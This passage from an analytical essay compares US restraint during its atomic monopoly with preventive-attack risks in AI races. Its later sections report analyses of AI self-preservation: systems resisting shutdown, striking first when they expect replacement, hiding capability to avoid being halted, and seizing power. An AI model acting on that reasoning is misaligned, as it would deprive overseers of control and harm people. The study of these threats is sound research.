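| January 1951 | Stuart Symington | Chairman of the National Security Resources Board | Air and naval war on China, and atomic attack on the Soviet Union if it joined in |
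| Spring 1953 | Steering committee of Project Solarium, a policy review | Advised Eisenhower's government | Tell Moscow to come to terms within two years or face the prospect of general war |
| May 1954 | Advanced Study Group of the Joint Chiefs | Briefed Eisenhower | Consider provoking a war before the Soviet Union has many hydrogen bombs |

### Why so much of it came after 1949

The advocates with the best access to the president spoke up when it was too late to stop the first Soviet bomb. RAND judges that calls for preventive war were most frequent in the late 1940s, but most of those came from airmen, writers and politicians out of office. It finds no sign that the calls increased just after the Soviet test. Some historians have claimed that Forrestal, Symington and Vandenberg urged Truman to start a war during the Berlin blockade, but RAND finds no evidence for this. Russell Buhite and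 Christopher Hamel cover the allegation in *War for Peace* (1990), their history of the debate up to 1955.

The Korean War set off the first wave of high-level advocacy for preventive war. Matthews spoke two months after North Korea invaded the South, and Smith and Symington raised the matter after Chinese troops entered the war. They were reacting to a war that was going badly, and to what they saw as Moscow's part in it, more than to any new estimate of Soviet atomic strength. This fits poorly with a theory in which the shift in power is the only motive. It fits Levy's account better, because evidence that a rival will fight makes a later war seem more likely.

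The second wave of calls for preventive war, in 1953 and 1954, does follow the balance of power. In August 1953, the month the Soviet Union tested its intermediate type of hydrogen bomb, the Air Force chief of staff, General Nathan Twining, briefed the Joint Chiefs on a study which argued that the United States would soon be in a "militarily unmanageable" position. The Soviet Union had not yet built the arsenal these officers feared, one able to devastate the United States.

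There were also practical reasons for the delay. Until 1949 official forecasts suggested that the monopoly would last several more years, and for most of that time the American arsenal was tiny. The nature of Soviet policy was still in dispute in 1946. The Office of Net Assessment study suggests that preventive war never got a serious hearing partly because Kennan saw Stalin as much less of an adventurer than Hitler. Officials who accepted that view could expect containment to work.

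### The refusals of 1950

On 25 August 1950 Matthews told a crowd at the Boston Navy Yard that Americans should be willing to pay any price for peace, even starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". According to *What Are We Waiting For*, a history of the controversy that followed, he compared such "aggressors for peace" with the patriots of the American Revolution, who had started a war with Britain for freedom. A *New York Times* article speculated that the speech was a trial balloon for Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, who was said to be promoting the same doctrine in private. If so, support for preventive war reached the top of the Pentagon.

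Truman rebuked Matthews. Within days the Air Force removed Anderson, who had told an Alabama newspaper that if he got the order he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week". Symington received only a rude note, in which Truman called his memorandum "Top Secret malarky". This difference suggests that Truman objected most to officials advocating a preventive war in public, where allies and the Soviet government could hear them. His note to Symington dismissed the idea without giving a moral reason.

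In a radio speech on 1 September 1950, a week after the Boston speech, Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States" (Truman Library, 1950). This was the seventh of eight points in a speech about Korea. Truman also said that he did not want the fighting to become a general war, urged the Chinese people to stay out of it, and announced plans to increase the armed forces from about one and a half million to nearly three million people. He may have believed what he said about dictators, but he also had good reason to reassure other countries while he rearmed.

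The government had already rejected preventive war in secret. NSC-68, which Truman received in April 1950, listed war as one of four possible courses, along with continuing current policies, isolation and a rapid build-up of strength. NSC-68 acknowledged that some Americans favoured a deliberate war, but objected that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union give in and that Soviet forces could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia. It also argued that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. It allowed a first strike only against an attack that was already under way or about to come, which ruled out preventive war but permitted preemption.

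NSC-68 also ruled out the kind of ultimatum that Russell had wanted. It said that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into agreements. It presented this as a fact about American policy and gave no calculation to support it.

Officials did not agree on what a war with the Soviet Union would be for. On 22 August 1950, three days before Matthews spoke, the Joint Chiefs asked for clear objectives in case of a global war. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze's staff drafted NSC-79, which set out three possible aims: an American peace imposed on the world, a world government, or a balance of power. Acheson, by then Secretary of State, stopped the work because he feared that word of an approved plan would get out, with catastrophic results. The risk of a leak to the press would have been much lower in a dictatorship.

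### Do democracies fight preventive wars?

The best-known argument that democracy explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union comes from the political scientist Randall Schweller. He argued that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, but that no democracy has ever started one. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (Schweller 1992) classified cases in which a dominant power faced a rising challenger by the type of government on each side. Declining democracies accommodated democratic challengers, and formed defensive alliances or built up their own arms against authoritarian ones. Britain's acceptance of American growth at the end of the nineteenth century fits this pattern, as do the alliance the United States formed in 1949 and its rearmament from 1950.

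The pattern is suggestive, but few democracies have been in this position. Suppose, for illustration, that declining dictatorships attack in 30% of such cases and that democracies are no different. The chance that five declining democracies would all keep the peace is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. With ten cases it falls to about 3%. The strength of the argument therefore depends heavily on the number of cases, and so on how one counts them. The United States in 1945–49 is also one of the cases the theory has to explain, so it cannot count both as evidence for the rule and as something the rule independently predicted.

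Levy, in *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), disputed the claim that democracies do not act preventively. He and others have cited examples including Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956 and its air strike on an Iraqi reactor in 1981. RAND calls the 1981 raid and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 classic preventive attacks. Schweller's defenders can answer that his rule concerns a dominant power and a challenger that might overtake it. The 1981 raid was not a war, and Iraq in 2003 was never going to overtake the United States. This answer is fair, but it limits a claim about democracies in general to a handful of great powers.

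Authoritarian leaders have also refused preventive wars out of concern for their country's reputation and doubt about the future, reasons that sound much like the American ones and do not depend on elections. Silverstone (2009), in *Chinese Attitudes on Preventive War and the "Preemption Doctrine"*, finds that Mao Zedong resisted the option because the side that struck first would lose the sympathy of world opinion. Otto von Bismarck, who served a Prussian king, opposed starting a war merely because one might be inevitable later, since he could not "look into Providence's cards".

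Copeland thinks that economic and potential power mattered more than the type of government. On his account, a dictator with Truman's enormous economic lead would also have tried an arms race first. That claim can't be tested directly, but NSC-68 offers some support. In it, the National Security Council wrote that the free world's economic and military potential was "far superior" to that of the Soviet Union and its satellites, and proposed turning that potential into forces, which is how leaders would reason if he is right. Schweller's rule adds little to this explanation unless one can show that American officials would have chosen war if they had not had to answer to voters.

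### A norm against striking first

Silverstone offers a different domestic explanation, which does not require that democracies always behave alike. He argued in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), and again in 2009, that by 1945 a rule had developed under which preventive war counted as aggression. Before 1914 most governments regarded war as a sovereign right. After 1918 the Treaty of Versailles blamed Germany for starting the First World War, although German leaders had seen it as a defence against Russia's growing strength. The attack on Pearl Harbor and the trials of German and Japanese leaders after the Second World War made the rule against preventive war much more vivid for Americans. The Allies hanged Japan's wartime prime minister, Hideki Tojo, who had insisted that the war was self-defence.

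This affected people who were not pacifists, such as Henry Stimson, who had run the War Department while it built the atomic bomb. In 1947 he defended the Nuremberg trials, saying that aggressive war was a crime against mankind, and some months later he called the argument for preventive war "worse than nonsense". RAND quotes his belief that "Americans as conquerors would be terribly miscast". John Foster Dulles, the future Secretary of State, said in 1948 that it was unthinkable for the United States to start such a war.

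Few Americans wanted a preventive war. In a Gallup poll of July 1950, just after the invasion of South Korea, 14% wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union. In 1954 Gallup asked whether the country should go to war "now while we still have the advantage" in atomic and hydrogen bombs. Slightly fewer than 14% agreed and 75% disagreed. The American stockpile had grown more than fivefold between the two polls, but support for war had not grown. The questions were different, though, and by 1954 the Soviet Union could strike back, so fear of retaliation may have offset any confidence the larger arsenal gave people.

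Congress was less united against the idea than the public. Senator John McClellan advocated preventive war even before the Korean War, and Senator Paul Douglas argued for taking the fight to Moscow once that war had begun. But the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, which makes a surprise attack difficult. Eisenhower considered this problem in his diary in January 1956, after a briefing on the effects of a Soviet nuclear attack. He thought that even with a month's warning, the United States could reduce its losses only by attacking first. This would violate American traditions and apparently require Congress to meet in secret, vote for war, and stay in session until the war began, which he thought impossible. He was writing about preemption. A preventive war would have been even harder to put to a vote, since no Soviet attack would have been imminent.

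The norm against preventive war can weaken, so it can help explain changes in American policy. By Silverstone's account, Clinton's government considered attacking North Korea in 1994 and decided against it because of the military risks, without treating preventive war as shameful. George W. Bush's government then openly defended preventive war as self-defence, and invaded Iraq. The United States was a democracy throughout, so its type of government cannot explain why it attacked in 2003 but not in 1950. If the invasion was a preventive war, a change in what Americans thought acceptable can help explain the difference. But the military risks had also changed, since Iraq, unlike the Soviet Union in 1950, had no army that could overrun Western Europe.

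Trachtenberg doubts that such scruples ran very deep among leaders. In *Preventive War and U.S. Foreign Policy* (2007), he argued that preventive thinking had been common in American policy long before George W. Bush. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, a set of reviews of his collected essays, report that he had once thought otherwise and that his research changed his mind. Richard Betts admired him for admitting this, but thought him slightly too sympathetic to the logic of preventive war and too ready to blur it with preemption. Robert Jervis questioned more broadly whether leaders' scattered remarks add up to the coherent policy Trachtenberg finds in them, since leaders often improvise and contradict themselves, and a president who wonders aloud about a war may not be pursuing a strategy.

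### Conscience and cost

What people said in private, and what they knew at the time, is better evidence of how much scruples about preventive war mattered than their speeches, which cannot settle the question.

Because of atomic secrecy, most opponents of preventive war did not know how few bombs the United States had or how badly prepared its bombers were. The generals who favoured attacking were among the few who did. Truman himself got no formal briefing on the size of the stockpile until April 1947, and it shocked him. So when men like Stimson and Dulles rejected preventive war in 1947 and 1948, they probably thought it would be easier to win than it would have been. The weakness of the American arsenal therefore cannot explain their refusal. They did know that the Red Army could march west, however, so the expected losses in a war may still have influenced them.

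Some private papers also show sincere moral objections. In May 1954 General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, heard the Advanced Study Group propose provoking a war. He wrote in a memorandum for the record that the idea was "contrary to every principle upon which our Nation has been founded". He was not writing for the public, although the Army also had little to gain from a war fought by bombers.

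The presidents' own papers are more mixed. RAND reports that Truman's diary shows him thinking of ending the Korean War by sending Stalin a nuclear ultimatum. He did not send one, but he would hardly have considered it if he had regarded the threat as morally impossible. In June 1954 Dulles, by then Secretary of State, warned that American alliances might fall apart, and Eisenhower asked whether the United States should "now get ready to fight the Soviet Union". He added that he had raised the question before, and never facetiously. In the remarks that survive, his doubts were often practical. He thought occupying the defeated countries was far beyond American resources, and once said that the only thing worse than losing a global war was winning one. In January 1955 he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war outright.

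The officers who briefed Eisenhower thought the growth of the American arsenal made preventive war more attractive. A Pentagon study of February 1955 gives reasons why he might have disagreed. The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group estimated that a coordinated atomic offensive would kill 60 million people and practically wipe out Soviet bloc industry, but it could not guarantee that the attack would destroy the Soviet atomic force. It also doubted that the allies could hold Central Europe for more than a month or two with the weapons then assigned to the task. The United States could destroy far more than at the time of the Harmon report but was no better able to protect anyone. The refusals of 1954 and 1955 therefore fit the explanation that American leaders rejected preventive war because of the losses they expected, though this does not rule out moral objections.

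The bargaining models give a rough idea of how strong a scruple had to be to prevent war. Take the earlier case in which the American chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and the two sides would split the savings from peace evenly. War was worth starting if it destroyed less than 31% of the stake, and the estimate from the Offtackle plan was 27%. Political and moral objections equivalent to losing another 4% of the stake would have been enough to prevent it. But if the Soviet Union could have dictated terms afterwards, the limit was 71%, and the same objections would have made no difference. In these models, a scruple changes the decision only when the other losses from war have already brought a government close to choosing peace.

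A later episode suggests how American leaders weighed a much less demanding attack. In July 1963 China was close to its first atomic test, and Kennedy thought it might become the main American antagonist by the end of the decade. He told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. RAND finds no record that Harriman ever proposed a strike, and Khrushchev showed no interest in the subject. The next year Lyndon Johnson decided against attacking, which Silverstone attributes to the political damage Johnson expected at home and abroad.

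Kennedy's instruction is evidence that an American president could consider a preventive attack. But bombing a few installations in western China would have killed far fewer people than an atomic war against Soviet cities. Dulles had objected to any man deciding that mankind would benefit from "the killing of tens of millions of people", and that objection weakens as the number falls. The only war the United States had planned in 1949 was a very large one, which largely explains both the strong moral objection to preventive war and its heavy military burden.

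## The same models applied to advanced AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the American monopoly as a precedent in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on machines much more intelligent than people. He asked what a group would do with a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough to let it dominate the world. He thought the United States might have had one after 1945, or could have built one. People at the time proposed using the American lead either to threaten any country that tried to build a bomb or to set up a strong international authority. Bostrom argued that a human government might hold back for reasons such as uncertainty, caution about risk and trouble coordinating its own officials, and that a superintelligent machine might have few of these reasons. The United States had only thirteen bombs in mid-1947, which was hardly a decisive advantage, but later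 writers on AI have kept asking what would restrain a state or a machine that had one.

Much of this later work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all of them. Some writers apply the bargaining models to countries racing to build such systems, and others to conflict between people and the systems.

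### Rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country's rivals would sabotage its bid for dominance in AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, rivals would be in danger whether the country kept control of a superintelligent system, which it could use against them, or lost control of it, which would endanger everyone. They would therefore threaten cyberattacks on the project, and the threat alone might stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side starts a nuclear war because the other could still retaliate.

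In Fearon's terms, the country that leads in AI is the rising state and the one behind it is declining. In 1945, by contrast, the leader in atomic weapons expected to decline. The MAIM argument also includes the danger that a country loses control of its AI system, which the Soviet bomb did not pose because a bomb has no goals of its own. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that the leading country will lose control of its system, and a 50% chance that it will use the system to dominate others if it keeps control. The rival then sees a 65% chance of disaster. A perfectly reliable promise not to dominate anyone would cut this only to 30%, so solving the commitment problem would not remove the motive to attack.

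In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) distinguish attacks to prevent a monopoly on AGI from attacks to preserve one. They judge both unlikely, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. One possible reason, under the models, is that a state that already has AGI may have new weapons that make attacking easier. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly, the closest precedent, end without a war.

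### AI systems as parties to the conflict

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same theory to AI systems that have goals conflicting with people's, can plan strategically, and together have roughly as much power as humanity. One reader of the paper's online introduction objected that AI doom might be more like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. Goldstein largely accepts this for systems far stronger than people, and leaves them out of his analysis because a side that can win while losing almost nothing has no reason to bargain.

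In these models, humanity is the declining side. Goldstein expects AI systems to grow stronger as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and thinks they may eventually speed up their own improvement. That would make it hard to believe an AI system's promise to keep to today's terms. Some of the obvious bargains would also shift power. An AI that accepted an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would people who let an AI improve itself. These concessions resemble the mountain pass, which a state cannot give up gradually.

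In Fearon's model the rising state never attacks, but Goldstein points out that it might strike first if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop this idea in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. According to *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, people have reason to shut down an AI that uses resources for ends they do not share, and the AI has reason to resist because it cannot pursue its goals once it is off. Each side does better by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets out a similar game. If the AI gains nothing by seizing control, either peace or conflict is possible, depending on what each side expects. If it does gain, conflict is the only equilibrium.

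An AI system that expects its developers to replace it is in the position of a declining state, even if AI in general is becoming more powerful. Suppose a stake is worth 10 in total and a system gets 0.2 per period by cooperating. If it expects a successor with different goals after one period, cooperating is worth 0.2, and a 2% chance of winning the whole stake is worth as much. If the successor will pursue the same goals, cooperating is worth 2, and the system needs a 20% chance to match it. Both figures ignore losses from fighting. The motive to fight depends on the system having long-term goals that its replacement would abandon, and a system that wants what people want would not have this motive.

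### The size and speed of the power shift

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would shift power very far between countries that have nuclear weapons. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI would undo nuclear deterrence only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Such a strike would need thousands of steps to go right without a full rehearsal, and the other side could add decoys, move its missiles or hide bombs in the attacker's own country. North Korea has about 7% as many people as the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI second would not be bad enough to justify attacking the country in the lead.

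A Soviet bomb was going to expose American cities to nuclear attack, but American and Chinese cities are already exposed and, on Fearon's argument, would stay exposed whoever built AGI first. This is a large difference from 1945–49, and it makes war between states less likely. Fearon allows that better targeting could help a state seize marginal territory, for example in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. Such a shift could still matter a great deal to the states involved.

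The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, replies that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. Levy made the same point about decline in general. In *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025) quotes Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that the odds of attack are highest if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. He warns that advisers who convince leaders that AI is immensely powerful may make them more willing to attack. The CIA's mistaken forecast in 1949 had the opposite effect, giving American officials a reason to wait.

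The speed of the shift is more disputed. Mueller expects AGI to take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces, and Fearon thinks factories and organisations would slow it down. That would resemble the Soviet Union's slow progress from one test to a usable arsenal. If AI can rapidly improve itself, as Goldstein fears, the shift could be much faster than anything in the 1940s. For relations between people and AI systems, the size and speed of the shift both suggest more danger than in 1949. Fearon's argument is less reassuring there because it rests on nuclear deterrence between states, and he says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves.

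### What an attack would cost

In 1949 an American preventive attack would have meant a third world war. Mueller lists far less destructive ways to disrupt an AI project, including cyberattacks and sabotage, and notes that the victim might not be able to prove who was responsible. But any attack on a nuclear power carries some risk of nuclear war, which the United States did not face before August 1949. An attack today would therefore probably harm the attacker less, though its worst possible outcome is worse.

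Suppose that a state would lose 0.2 of the stake every year once a rival had AGI, that sabotage carries a 5% chance of a war in which the attacker would lose five times the stake, and that the discount factor is 0.9. The expected loss from war is 0.25 of the stake. Delaying the rival by one year prevents a loss of only 0.2, so sabotage is not worthwhile, but a two-year delay prevents a loss of 0.38, which makes it worthwhile. The case for attacking depends on how long the damage lasts, as it did in the 1940s.

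Burdette and Demelash recommend making attacks harder by dispersing and hardening data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the Cold War and proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out attacks. Stalin had a cruder form of protection, an army that could seize Western Europe. Unlike that army, hardened data centres threaten nobody, but hardening them costs money and could prompt a country that hopes to rely on sabotage to act before the work is finished.

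At first, people can stop a dangerous AI system without a war by halting its development. Truman had no way to stop the Soviet project from Washington. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models people as halting development when they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off than the present one, even though both sides would lose the gains from further progress. Because halting does not require a war, early action is more likely than in 1949 but also much less destructive, provided people can still halt development.

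### Seeing the rival's progress

American aircraft detected the first Soviet test from radioactive dust, but no such easily detected evidence would reveal a new AI system. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors could not verify limits on either without seeing military and commercial secrets. Miles Brundage is somewhat more hopeful because advanced chips come from few suppliers and each can do only a limited amount of computation. An inspector who knew where the chips were could ask what each large group of them was doing.

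Poor visibility is a problem for MAIM. In the earlier example from Debs and Monteiro's model, the threat of attack kept a state from arming if the chance of detection was at least two-thirds. If the gain from arming were three times as large, the chance of detection would have to be almost 90%. A programme to build a decisive superintelligence would therefore be the hardest to deter.

*The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues that MAIM's threats do not produce a stable equilibrium and make miscalculation more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, and that stabilising measures could make the threats safer. The first claim is plausible if the advantage is insurmountable, but a first Soviet bomb did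 not give the Soviet Union such an advantage, so American restraint in 1949 neither confirms nor refutes it.

It is not clear that less visibility into rivals' progress makes war more likely. Sarah Kreps argues that a long period in which nobody knows how far rivals have advanced is the most dangerous, and that a faster, more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety. Bas and Coe's model gives a reason to doubt Kreps, since a state that cannot tell when its rival is one step from success never sees an obvious last chance to attack.

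Between people and AI systems, both strength and progress are uncertain. Goldstein notes that test scores don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, that nobody has fought such a war before, and that people may be overconfident because they refuse to think of machines as opponents. Mohseni adds that if people halted AI solely because it was capable, even a well-meaning system might prefer to look less capable, and recommends against relying on capability alone.

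### Alternatives to conflict

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Making restraint believable is difficult. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The first obstacle they identify is that a penalty that would deter the United States from breaking its word now may seem trivial once AI has made it far stronger. The second is that the country's intentions may change with its leaders or its power. Fearon's model includes the first obstacle but not the second, because the states' aims in it never change.

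Patell and Guest think restraint could still help because rivals will be uncertain about several things. Suppose China puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 50%, the chance that the United States will get it at 60%, and the chance that it would use it to destroy the Chinese government at 50%. Multiplied together, these put the danger at 15%. Reassurance that cut the last figure to 20% would lower the danger to 6%, which might be enough to make an attack seem unwise. Mueller suggests that China may not want to attack, and might instead let the Americans go first and then steal the results, much as the Soviet Union did with the American bomb design.

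Some writers look to the Baruch Plan for a model. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from it for AI and finds that radical schemes of international control can win wide support, though the support may be shallow or cynical. Brundage's proposal is similar to the plan in some ways. He wants countries to agree on safety standards and audits, with penalties ranging from loss of access to chips to military action in extreme cases. Baruch also wanted punishment to be guaranteed, which made his plan harder for Moscow to accept.

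Vaynman and Volpe's approach is closer to that of Acheson's consultants, who wanted violations to be easy to recognise. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example with special hardware. Companies that joined would gain access to government contracts and markets. This would be much less demanding than handing the technology to an international authority, but it would not stop anyone from building superintelligence in a civilian laboratory.

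Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that people and AIs both gain from continued trade. They set aside the most capable systems, which may need nothing from people. Mohseni's model shows why that exclusion matters. If AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. An AI that does not care about people will leave them that tenth only if their cooperation adds more than a tenth to its output, or if they can hurt it badly enough by refusing. Even then, an AI with strong bargaining power might leave them less. Mohseni therefore wants people to build devices that bind AI to future terms while people can still halt its development, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater strength.

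Western governments after 1947 could respond to Soviet growth by strengthening themselves and their allies. States racing to build AI have similar options, and may have more time than they fear. But people who depended on machines for most of their output would find it harder to keep up with them. Their main alternative would be to slow the machines down, which Goldstein recommends doing by capping AI capabilities.

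### What would restrain the attacker

Truman had to consider allies, a Congress with the power to declare war, and a public that mostly opposed starting one. Covert sabotage of a data centre would avoid many of these restraints because it needs no congressional vote and could kill very few people. The moral and political restraints of 1949 would therefore discourage sabotage less, though they would discourage open war about as much as they did then.

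Domestic politics may also do little to enforce promises. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained from it. The United States is not a single actor, either. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, but expects the government to take a larger role if China starts attacking projects.

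An AI system would not have to answer to voters or allies, so any restraint would have to come from its own goals. Mohseni finds that an AI with insatiable goals will hold back once it no longer needs people only if it cares almost entirely about them, because every resource it leaves them could serve its other goals. If its goals can be satisfied, much less concern for people is enough. Restraint also has to survive competition among AI systems. Suppose well-behaved systems leave a tenth of their resources to people, harmful ones leave nothing, and systems grow in proportion to what they keep. If monitors catch half of the harmful systems, they must take at least a fifth of each caught system's resources to stop the harmful kind from spreading.
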